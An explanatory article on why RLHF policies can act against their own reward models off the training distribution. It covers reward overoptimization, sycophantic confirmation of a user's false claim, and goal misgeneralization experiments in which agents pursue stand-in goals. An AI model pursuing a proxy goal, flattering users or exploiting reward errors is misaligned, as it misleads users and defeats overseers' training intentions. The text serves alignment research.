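# Comparing reward model judgments with policy behavior off the training distribution

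## What is a reward model, and how can a trained policy come to disagree with it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. The model being trained, called the policy, writes the answers. A second model, the reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, a single number that estimates how well people would like that answer to that prompt. Training adjusts the policy's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, so that answers with high scores become more probable. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems.

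Both models learn from a limited set of prompts, and users later send other kinds. On an unfamiliar prompt, the policy may write a poor answer even though the reward model would score a better answer higher. This failure needs a different remedy from a reward model error. More human judgments for the reward model would not help by themselves, because it already ranks the two answers correctly and the fault lies in how its rankings carried over into the policy's behavior.

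### The three stages of RLHF

Most descriptions of reward models follow the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The prompt "Do you know who the South African president is?" can show how the recipe works. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, takes this prompt from PRISM, a dataset of the preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries.

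Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. A person writes a good answer to the prompt, naming Cyril Ramaphosa, and the model trains to reproduce it one word-piece at a time. Ouyang and colleagues did this with about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model can follow instructions, but its training included no examples of answers to avoid.

The reward model comes next, and it learns from comparisons. In the PRISM example one language model, Flan-T5-XXL, had answered "Jacob Zuma", whose presidency ended in 2018. Another, GPT-4, had named Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. Training on this pair means making the following quantity small:

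loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the other answer, and r the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a person will prefer y⁺. This assumption is called the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and training would push the scores toward the human ranking. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and trained on every pair within each ranking.

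The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change the loss, so a score of 1.3 means little on its own, and the loss gives no basis for comparing scores across prompts. The statement "the reward model rejects the policy's answer" therefore has a clear meaning only if we specify another answer to the same prompt that received a higher score.

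In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the prompt arrives without any human answer. The policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes one itself. The reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's weights a little. If the policy writes "Jacob Zuma" on one attempt and "Cyril Ramaphosa" on another, the higher score for Ramaphosa makes that answer more likely from then on. Over many such steps, training tries to maximize the average of

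r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, usually the SFT model. The part that begins with β is the KL penalty. It charges the policy for moving away from the reference model, and β sets the price. If the Ramaphosa answer has become three times as probable as it was under the reference model, and β is 0.1, the charge is 0.1 × log 3, or about 0.11, so a score of 2.0 counts as 1.89. In the InstructGPT work the average ran over about 31,000 prompts from customers. Nothing in the objective bears directly on prompts outside that set. What the policy writes there depends on how the changes to its weights happen to generalize.

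### Why the reward model is absent when the policy is in use

The policy and the reward model are separate networks. Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from an SFT model by removing the final layer, which produces words, and training the model to output a number instead. It had 6 billion parameters, while the largest InstructGPT policy had 175 billion. The two models therefore have related origins, but they train on different data and for different tasks.

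The reward model's score affects the policy only by changing its weights during training. In ordinary use after training, prompts go only to the policy, so a developer could delete the reward model without users seeing any difference. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that in PPO and similar methods, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and that a trained agent need not end up aiming at reward at all. One commenter objected that the training process does search for policies that obtain a lot of reward. Turner's argument is based on reasoning about how the updates work, and he notes that he had not analyzed pretrained language models. This section relies only on the weaker claim that a policy trained on a reward model's scores has no access to them when it answers a new prompt.

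Some systems do consult a reward model when they act. The simplest method is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, say 16, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's weights. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a more elaborate case, the planning agent PlaNet. It generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and uses a learned reward model to estimate the total reward of each before choosing. In such systems, an accurate reward model directly influences behavior, even in new situations. By default, a language model answers without consulting a reward model.

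### New prompts and new answers

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of unfamiliar input to a reward model. Prompt shift is a change in the prompts between training and testing. In their example, a reward model trained on comparisons of Reddit post summaries has to compare summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. Answer shift, which they call response shift, is a change in the source of the answers while the prompts stay the same. To create it, they had two versions of Llama 3, one with further preference training and one without, write new answers to the prompts in an existing preference dataset.

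RLHF itself causes answer shift. As the policy changes, it begins to write answers unlike those that people compared to train the reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) points out that reward models are typically inaccurate on examples unlike their training data, and that the policy will tend to produce such examples. Prompt shift, by contrast, comes from outside RLHF and affects both the policy and the reward model.

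When a deployed policy answers an unfamiliar prompt, both the prompts and the answers have shifted, because the prompt is new and the answer comes from a policy that RLHF has altered. A reward model used to check that answer could fail even if it passed a test on new prompts with familiar answers. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) measures reward models under a shift in prompts, in answers, and in both.

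### Four combinations of reward model and policy

Suppose no training prompt contained a false statement by the user, and a user now writes, "Jacob Zuma is still the president of South Africa, right?" The policy can confirm the mistake or correct it, and the reward model can score either reply higher, so there are four possible cases.

| | The policy answers well | The policy answers badly |
|---|---|---|
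| **The reward model ranks the answers correctly** | The policy corrects the user, and the reward model scores the correction higher. | The policy confirms the mistake, and the reward model scores the correction higher. |
| **The reward model ranks them wrongly** | The policy corrects the user, and the reward model scores the false confirmation higher. | The policy confirms the mistake, and the reward model scores the confirmation higher. |

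The upper right shows the case at issue, an accurate rejection, in which the reward model scores the policy's answer below the alternative and an independent judge agrees. At the lower left, the reward model also rejects the policy's answer, but wrongly. A count of all rejections would mix these two cases, so disagreement alone does not show which model is wrong. The judge can also be wrong. The labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so a single mismatch between a judge and a model is weak evidence about which one is wrong.

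Overoptimization belongs at the lower right. Liu and colleagues describe it by separating the true usefulness of an answer from the learned score, which only estimates it. Training selects for the score, so if a reward model is accurate on average but overrates a few kinds of answer, such as long or repetitive ones, training steers the policy toward those. Casper and colleagues note that without a KL penalty, language models in reinforcement learning often end up producing nonsensical text. Researchers have measured how overoptimization grows with more training. It differs from accurate rejection because the bad answer gets a high score, so checking the policy against its own reward model would not detect the problem.

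Incompetence is harder to separate from the case at issue because both fall in the same cell. If a question is in a language the policy barely handles, the policy may write garbled text, and the reward model will correctly score a fluent answer higher. That rejection is accurate, but it shows only that the policy could do no better. Ngo and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a policy that behaved well in training can fail elsewhere. It can act incompetently on the new inputs (capability misgeneralization), or it can competently pursue the wrong high-level goal (goal misgeneralization).

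They illustrate why the difference matters with an agent that plans using a learned model of the world and a learned reward model. Improving the world model should reduce incompetent behavior, but if the reward model has a systematic bias, the same improvement can make matters worse because the agent plans more effectively toward the wrong goal. In their example the error is in the reward model, whereas in an accurate rejection the reward model is sound. The warning still applies to a policy that has learned a wrong goal in some other way, since making the policy more capable won't necessarily correct the goal.

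Deciding whether a policy could have done better requires a definition of ability. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provisionally defines a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, through a changed prompt or a small amount of extra training, makes it perform the task well. The policy in the Zuma example easily meets this definition, since it gives the right name when asked the plain question. Best-of-N is a rougher check. If one of 16 sampled answers is good, the policy has the ability, but if none is, it may lack the ability or show it only rarely.

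A reward model can accurately reject a capable policy's behavior even when that behavior is not goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues also require that the bad behavior be consistent with some other goal, such as agreeing with the user. Establishing this would take a pattern across many prompts, so a single careless answer is not enough.

### What correct rewards leave undecided

Casper and colleagues state that policies can do badly in deployment "even if rewards seen during training were perfectly correct". They class this as a fundamental limitation of RLHF, meaning a problem that no improvement within the method would fully remove. They reason that the conditions of use can always differ from those of training, and that a policy can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the true goal. Their evidence includes experiments with game-playing agents. In one of these, CoinRun,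 an agent trained to reach a coin ran to the end of the level instead when the coin was moved.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example closer to language models. An agent trains to predict whether pieces of code are correct, and every label it receives is right. It might learn to predict correctness, or it might learn to predict what the human engineer would say, which gives the same answers as long as the engineer makes no mistakes. Both policies are optimal in training and differ only on code written to deceive the engineer. More labels of the same kind would not show which policy the agent has learned.

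*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) suggests a heuristic for how training picks between such candidates. If a language model behaves roughly like a mixture of several policies, reinforcement learning may mostly make the model act more often on whichever policy earns the most reward on the training prompts, without changing the policies themselves much. On other prompts, the model would then do whatever that policy already did. In the Zuma example, a tendency to be agreeable and a tendency to be accurate could earn the same scores until a user asserted something false. How well this heuristic fits a given model has to be tested.

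Even so, the reward model could be wrong on the new prompt. Casper and colleagues' claim is about the rewards given in training, and they warn elsewhere in their survey that a reward model can itself generalize badly from correctly labeled data. It usually starts from a model much like the policy and learns from similar prompts, so the two could well fail on the same prompts. But the reward model may have an advantage because it trains on bad answers as well as good ones, and Lin and colleagues mention a conjecture from earlier work that telling a better answer from a worse one is easier than writing the better one. Neither consideration shows whether the reward model is right on a particular prompt, so it has to be tested separately on the same new prompts and the policy's actual answers to them.

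## How would one test whether a policy acts against its own reward model?

Comparing a policy's average reward model score on familiar and new kinds of prompts isn't enough to test whether it acts against its reward model. Most reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so their scores aren't necessarily comparable across prompts. Suppose a policy trained to summarize Reddit posts averages 1.8 on new Reddit posts and 0.4 on news articles. That drop doesn't establish that the reward model rates the news summaries as worse.

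### Why a falling average score is not a rejection

Because the training loss compares scores only within a prompt, a reward model could add 1.4 to the score of every Reddit summary and nothing to the score of any news summary without changing its loss. More generally, for any function C that depends on the prompt alone, the scores

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

fit the human comparisons exactly as well as r(x, y). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that two reward functions related in this way also have the same optimal policy under a KL penalty, so the reinforcement learning stage gives no reason to prefer one value of C(x) to another. The problem became practical for Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, who wanted to combine the scores of several reward models. If each model had settled on its own constant for a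 prompt, the median or minimum of their scores would mean nothing. They added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

Training the reward model on ratings of single answers would fix the constant. Comparisons between answers to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows such comparisons, but the training data doesn't usually include them.

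The same answer can score differently under different prompts. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only a demographic attribute in the prompt and rescored the same answers. Answers first sampled under prompts with the attribute "white" scored 0.331 higher with the "white" prompt than with the "black" one. Answers first sampled under the "black" prompts also scored higher with the "white" prompt, by 0.153. The part of this difference that is the same for all answers doesn't affect a training method that only compares answers to the same prompt, but it would distort any comparison of average scores between the two groups of prompts.

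Raw score levels do carry some information, however. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to select the top 30% of answers from a pool that spanned many prompts. People had rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The paper then subtracted from each score the mean score of separate reference answers to the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt intact. The subtraction replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers and lowered the selection's mean helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points. This happened even with the three models trained on pairwise comparisons, so their raw levels must have carried some information about which prompts had good answers. But the pairwise loss doesn't guarantee this, and it may not hold for a new kind of prompt, so a fall in average reward is at best a reason to look further.

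### Choosing the comparison answer

Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes the problem, because C(x) appears in both scores and cancels. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) argue on similar grounds in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that average reward is the wrong measure when preferences are the only evidence about it, and they use the win rate instead. The rejection rate is the share of prompts on which the policy's answer scores below the comparison answer, which is the comparison answer's win rate. Its meaning depends heavily on where the comparison answer comes from.

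A fixed reference answer is set before the test and is the same for every policy. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, define a good answer as one that beats such a reference. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that". A refusal would be too easy to beat on helpfulness, so for each prompt they drew 64 answers from the SFT model and used the 85th percentile of the scores as the reference. They advise choosing a reference that is good, that the model can plausibly reach, and that lies where the reward model's predictions are meaningful. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, also used fixed references, but they used GPT-4 instead of the reward model to compare answers.

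The rejection rate depends largely on where the threshold is set. For example, about 85% of the SFT model's own answers fall below the 85th percentile of their scores by definition. A threshold based on written references can also vary between datasets. If the reference summaries are better for news articles than for Reddit posts, the rejection rate will be higher on news even if the policy summarizes both equally well.

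An answer from the pre-RLHF model, usually the SFT model, is a cleaner baseline. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled one answer from each model for every prompt and compared the scores. If RLHF had changed nothing, each model's answer would score higher half the time. A rejection rate above 50% on new prompts would mean that RLHF had pushed the policy toward answers that its own reward model scores lower. This comparison can miss failures that predate RLHF. If the SFT model already confirmed a user's false claim that Jacob Zuma is still president, and the RLHF policy does the same, neither answer will consistently score lower.

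A third option is to draw N answers from the policy itself and take the one with the highest score. This comparison answer is certainly within the policy's reach, but its rejection rate is misleading. Draw 17 answers to one prompt and set one aside at random. All 17 come from the same distribution, so each has a 1 in 17 chance of having the top score. The answer set aside therefore falls below the best of the other 16 with probability 16/17, or 94%. In general the probability is

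N / (N + 1)

for an excellent policy and a terrible one alike. Someone who didn't know this could report that the reward model rejected 94% of a policy's answers, when the figure came entirely from the choice of N.

Gui and colleagues prove that this value is exact when scores vary continuously, so that ties never occur. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that in general it is an upper limit, because ties and repeated answers lower the win rate, with a tie counted as half a win. If a model has only two possible answers to a prompt and gives each half the time, its best-of-N answer has a win rate of at most 75% against a single answer, however large N is. A policy that nearly always gives the same answer to "What is the capital of France?" would have a win rate close to 50% on that prompt. The win rate therefore depends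 on how varied the policy's answers are, which may differ between familiar and new prompts.

The size of the score gap is more useful. Suppose the best of 16 answers beats a single answer by an average of 0.5 on familiar prompts and 2 on new ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 62% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. A widening gap suggests that the policy can still write answers its reward model scores highly, but does so less consistently. A narrow gap is harder to interpret. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 lies about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, so the gap mainly measures how much the scores vary. A policy that confirms the false claim about Zuma in all 16 samples will show almost no gap.

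Drawing the N answers from the pre-RLHF model avoids part of this difficulty. With N = 16, the policy's answer will lose to the best of them about 94% of the time if RLHF changed nothing. If RLHF shifted the policy as much as best-of-16 selection would have, it will lose half the time. A loss rate that rose from 50% on familiar prompts toward 94% on new ones would show that RLHF had less effect on the new ones.

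| Comparison answer | Rejection rate if RLHF changed nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | Depends on the reference | Its quality can differ between datasets, and the policy may be unable to match it. |
| One answer from the pre-RLHF model | 50% | It can miss failures that RLHF left in place. |
| Best of 16 from the policy | Up to 94%, as for any policy | The rate says little, and the gap misses consistent failures. |
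| Best of 16 from the pre-RLHF model | Up to 94% | It may select answers that the reward model overrates. |

### The rate of accurate rejection

For a rejection to count as accurate, an independent judge must also agree with it, which matters most on unfamiliar prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a sequence of reinforcement learning stages for reasoning models, reports that RLHF often became unstable or even collapsed on prompts unlike the reward model's training data, because the rewards were inaccurate or misleading. The developers therefore restricted RLHF to prompts from the reward model's dataset. On the prompts they left out, a rejection by the reward model alone would have been weak evidence that an answer was bad.

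The rate of accurate rejection is the share of all tested prompts on which both the reward model and the judge prefer the comparison answer. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic and assume 1,000 prompts of each kind.

| Hypothetical result | Familiar prompts | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge finds the policy's answer worse | 150 | 300 |
| Reward model agrees with the judge on these | 120 | 210 |
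| Rate of accurate rejection | 12% | 21% |
| Share of judged failures that the reward model also rejects | 80% | 70% |

On the shifted prompts, 210 of 1,000 cases are accurate rejections, a rate of 21%. Some accurate rejections also occur on familiar prompts, so the effect of the shift is the difference between the two rates, 9 percentage points. With samples of this size, the uncertainty from chance alone would be about plus or minus 3 points.

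The rate is how often the policy's answer is worse multiplied by how often the reward model recognizes this. Here it is 30% × 70% = 21%. The product can rise even when the policy gets no worse. If the judge had also found 300 failures on familiar prompts, and the reward model had recognized only 40% of them, the rates would still have been 12% and 21%, but the whole difference would have come from the reward model. We therefore need to know both factors before we can attribute an increase to the policy.

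A reward model that chose between the two answers at random would agree with the judge on about 150 of the 300 failures, for a rate of 15%. On the familiar prompts, its rate would be 7.5%. Chance agreement could therefore account for most of the 9-point difference.

To rule this out, a study also has to check the reward model on the other 700 shifted prompts, where the judge did not find the policy's answer worse. Suppose there are no ties and the reward model wrongly rejects the policy's answer on 140 of them. It then agrees with the judge on 770 of the 1,000 prompts, well above chance, but only 210 of its 350 rejections are correct.

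A reward model's accuracy can fall close to chance. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) paired answers that a policy wrote during RLHF with the initial model's answers to the same prompts. The reward model's accuracy dropped to 58.10% on pairs of answers containing tokens (word-pieces) outside the distribution of its training data, and these pairs became more common as training went on. If the reward model in the example were right only that often on the 300 failures, it would agree with the judge on 174 of them, only 24 more than expected by chance. High accuracy on an ordinary test set would not rule this out, so researchers need to measure accuracy on the same pairs they use to count rejections.

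### How much rejection would perfect training leave?

Because of the KL penalty, even a policy that RLHF trained perfectly would sometimes give answers that its reward model rejects. The amount follows from the objective. For a single prompt, the ideal policy assigns each answer a probability π(y), with the probabilities adding up to 1, so as to maximize

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

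At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The derivative with respect to π(y), which is

r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β

must therefore have the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues build their training method on this formula, and Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, give a short derivation for a finite set of answers. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the per-prompt constant again drops out.

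Suppose the reference model confirms the false claim about Zuma with probability 0.9 and corrects it with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores the correction 2 points higher. With β = 1, the confirmation has a weight of 0.9 and the correction has a weight of 0.1 × e², or 0.74. The optimal policy corrects the user 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.9) = 45% of the time. Halving β to 0.5 raises the correction's weight to 0.1 × e⁴, or 5.46, and its probability to 86%. So, as a result of the developer's choice of β, even a perfectly trained policy gives the lower-scoring answer 55% of the time when β = 1 and 14% of the time when β = 0.5.

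In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) derived the same relation in terms of the share of human raters who prefer each answer. They used it to calculate how often an ideally trained policy would give the preferred answer the higher probability. For one open model, Gemma 7B IT, the result ranged from 67% to 100%, depending on β.

The penalty can't explain every rejection, though. Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their summarization experiments. At that value, the optimal policy in the Zuma example would almost never confirm the false claim, and a score advantage of 0.2 would be enough to give the correction a probability of 86%. If β is small and the reward model often rejects the policy's responses by a wide margin, there must be another explanation, such as training that stopped too early or didn't carry over to the new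 prompts.

The formula also gives a benchmark for unfamiliar prompts. A researcher can draw many answers from the reference model, weight each by exp(r/β), and calculate how often the optimal policy would give an answer that scores below the comparison. If the optimal policy would do so 14% of the time and the real policy does so 80% of the time, the penalty doesn't account for the 66-point difference. The estimate becomes unreliable when β is small or when high-scoring answers are so rare that few appear in the sample. Because the benchmark describes a policy optimized on the new prompts and the real policy was never trained on them, the difference measures how far the real policy falls short of the optimum but doesn't explain why.

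### Other ways to get the same number

Differences in length are likely to produce false signals. Eisenstein and colleagues show a long, unresponsive reply that all five reward models in a group scored as good. RLHF policies also tend to write longer answers, and Gui and colleagues found large differences in length that estimates of KL divergence did not reflect. If a reward model favors long answers and the policy writes short ones on a new kind of prompt, the reward model will reject more of them for that reason alone, and a judge with the same preference would call those rejections accurate. Comparing answers of similar length, or reporting the rejection rate separately for several ranges of length, would expose the problem.

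Sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more predictable when low and more random when high, affects the rate. If the policy that corrects the user 86% of the time gives single-token answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the two probabilities before rescaling them, which raises the correction's probability to 97%. Rejections fall from 14% to 3% with no change to the policy's weights. The settings used to generate the comparison answers also matter. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that the average score of their reference answers depended on which model wrote them and how it sampled. A fair test keeps all these settings the same for familiar and shifted prompts.

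The judge may be less independent than it seems. When Eisenstein and colleagues had reward models select the best of several answers, other reward models built from the same pretrained network also overrated the selected answers. Models from separate pretraining runs scored them noticeably lower. For evaluation, they used a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller ones. Because it might have shared their mistakes, they added a second judge, PaLM-2, which had not been trained on those comparisons. PaLM-2 judged each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer shown first, and the majority of 16 verdicts decided the winner. Even a separate model may share common weaknesses, such as a bias toward confident or lengthy prose, so people should check a sample of its verdicts.

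The policy might also have been unable to write the better answer. This matters most when the comparison answer is a fixed reference written by a human expert or a stronger model. Sampling 16 more answers from the policy for each prompt gives a rough check. Suppose that for 130 of the 210 accurate rejections in the example, the judge finds at least one of the 16 as good as the comparison answer. The rate of accurate rejections that the policy could have avoided is then 13%. The judge should make this comparison instead of the reward model, because the reward model's top pick of the 16 will sometimes be an answer it overrates. The same filter has to be applied to the familiar prompts before one rate is subtracted from the other.

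### What a decisive study must report

A study that could settle whether a policy acts against a reward model that is still accurate would need to report the following:

1. How the shifted prompts differ from those used to train the policy and from those used to train the reward model, since the two sets may not be the same.
2. Scores from the reward model that trained this policy, with the value of β and the amount of training. A better reward model built later would answer a different question.
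3. The source of the comparison answers, together with the number of samples, the temperature and the typical length of both sets of answers.
4. The full counts for familiar and for shifted prompts: how often the judge and the reward model both prefer the policy's answer, both prefer the comparison answer, or disagree in either direction, and how they treat ties.
5. The judge's origin, its training data, and its rate of agreement with people on the shifted prompts.
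6. The rejection rate to expect without any failure of generalization, from the pre-RLHF model and from the KL-penalized optimum.
7. The number of accurate rejections for which the policy produced an equally good answer in a stated number of attempts.
8. Results for answers of similar length.
9. Margins of error, and results from several training runs. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size that were almost equally accurate on familiar data but often disagreed on the answers of a policy after RLHF, so a result from one reward model may not hold for the next.

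## Can correct rewards in training produce a policy that fails elsewhere?

Correct rewards in training can produce a policy that fails elsewhere. The clearest demonstrations use a reward that a program computes from a fixed rule, such as 10 points for touching a coin. The rule is as correct on new inputs as it was in training, so it needs no independent judge, and an incorrect reward can't explain a policy's low score on those inputs. Most of these experiments contain no learned reward model, so they test only the policy and can't show whether a reward model would have stayed accurate.

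### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with PPO on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

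On those levels the agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, but they generally ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues plot how often this happened but don't state a percentage. An agent that ignored the coin would still run into it sometimes, so they also measured how often agents missed an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the visible coin less often than this baseline, which suggests that the coin had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues reran the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that the score, averaged over 10 training runs, was almost the same whether or not the coin was visible. Their agents seem to have collected coins only by accident.

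Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the misses, and more random placement helped further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to reach it anywhere at test time. The fix was easy because the researchers already knew which feature to vary. The original levels varied in many other ways, so the agents learned to get through unfamiliar levels, but the coin was always at the end.

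A few counterexamples in training don't always stop a policy from learning the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agents still went to the corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training and gradually enlarged that region. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer reliably earned the reward.

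In a third game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key it collected. When the test mazes held twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

One experiment in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" is weaker evidence that correct rewards can produce a policy that fails elsewhere. Agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, neither of which had earned reward in training. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about shape or color, and the training reward was consistent with both.

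The CoinRun agents also allow a comparison between a policy and a learned evaluator. PPO trains a second network, called the critic, to estimate how much reward the agent will earn from its current position onward. The critic helps guide training and is not used afterward. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

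Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy was therefore acting against the estimates of the critic that helped train it. But the critic was wrong too. It valued the wall and ignored the coin, so its lower estimate beyond the wall wasn't an accurate rejection of the agent's behavior. The researchers infer that a similar mismatch could cause failures even when the critic is right, but they don't demonstrate such a case.

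The argument depends on the agents being competent in the new levels. To judge competence less subjectively, Langosco and colleagues ask whether a path is better explained by an agent heading for some goal or by a device with fixed reactions to what is in front of it. They tried the method on paths they constructed in a small grid. The probability that the path came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for a policy that went efficiently to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that moved at random after a change of starting point. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so the evidence for competence in CoinRun comes from watching the agent get through the levels.

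### An agent that receives its own penalties

A policy that doesn't receive its reward when it acts, like the CoinRun agents or an ordinary language model, has no direct sign that something has gone wrong. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that did have such a sign, because its past reward was part of its input. Another team built the agent to study how agents learn from one another. It had to visit colored spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changed from episode to episode. It gained points for visiting the correct next sphere and lost points for visiting a wrong one.

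During training, the world sometimes contained a partner bot that visited the spheres in the correct order and could disappear partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. It received no direct reward for following, but its training included a side task of predicting the partner's position.

For the test, Shah and colleagues swapped in an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong sphere and never disappeared. The agent followed it from one penalty to the next and scored far worse than a policy that moved at random. An agent that stood still would usually have scored 0 or 1. The agent had all the information it needed to stop, but in training the partner had always been right, so following it had led to the same places as seeking reward. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, as an incompetent agent would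 in this environment.

Giving a policy its reward as an input is therefore not enough to make the policy act on that reward. The same might also be true of a language model that could read its reward model's scores while answering, although no one tested that here.

### Why the training reward doesn't settle the matter

These failures are cases of underdetermination, where two policies can score equally well in training but differ elsewhere, as with the agent that learned to check code. Shah and colleagues add that the policy that training produces depends on the network's starting weights, chance, and inductive bias, which is the tendency of a given network and algorithm to reach some solutions more readily than others.

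In one small example, an assistant books flights for a user called Alice and tries to infer her taste from her past choices. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night (1 or 0). Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant infers 1, −5 and 2, which would mean that she likes expensive flights and night flights.

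| Flight | Score with Alice's true weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| First list: cost 7, nonstop, night (her choice) | −10 | 9 |
| First list: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| First list: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Second list: cost 8, nonstop, night (her choice) | −11 | 10 |
| Second list: cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Second list: cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

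Both sets of weights rank Alice's choice first in both lists, because she picked the only nonstop flight each time and both sets strongly penalize stops. But they rank two nonstop flights differently when one is by day at a cost of 4 and the other is by night at a cost of 9. Her true weights score them −4 and −12, while the assistant's score them 4 and 11, so the assistant books the night flight, which she would like less. Every training example was correct, but none included a choice that would have revealed her views on price.

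Correct rewards can produce a policy that fails elsewhere even if the intended policy would earn slightly more reward in training. In one game, agents gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught them. Shields earned nothing but could destroy monsters. Some agents were trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and ate fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes. The short episodes did show that apples earned points and shields didn't, but a policy that overvalued shields lost little reward there. Training on 100-step episodes removed the problem.

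Langosco and colleagues expect that when several policies earn the same reward in training, training will favor stand-ins for the real goal that are easier to learn, because they use simpler features or because progress toward them comes more often. "Move right" is plausibly easier to learn than "find the coin and go to it". Their expectation is a reasonable guess about the direction of the bias, but a developer can't use it to predict which policy a particular training run will produce.

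The KL penalty doesn't remove the ambiguity either. With the penalty, there is one best distribution of answers for each training prompt, but two policies that match on all of those prompts get the same total reward after the penalty, even if they behave differently on other prompts.

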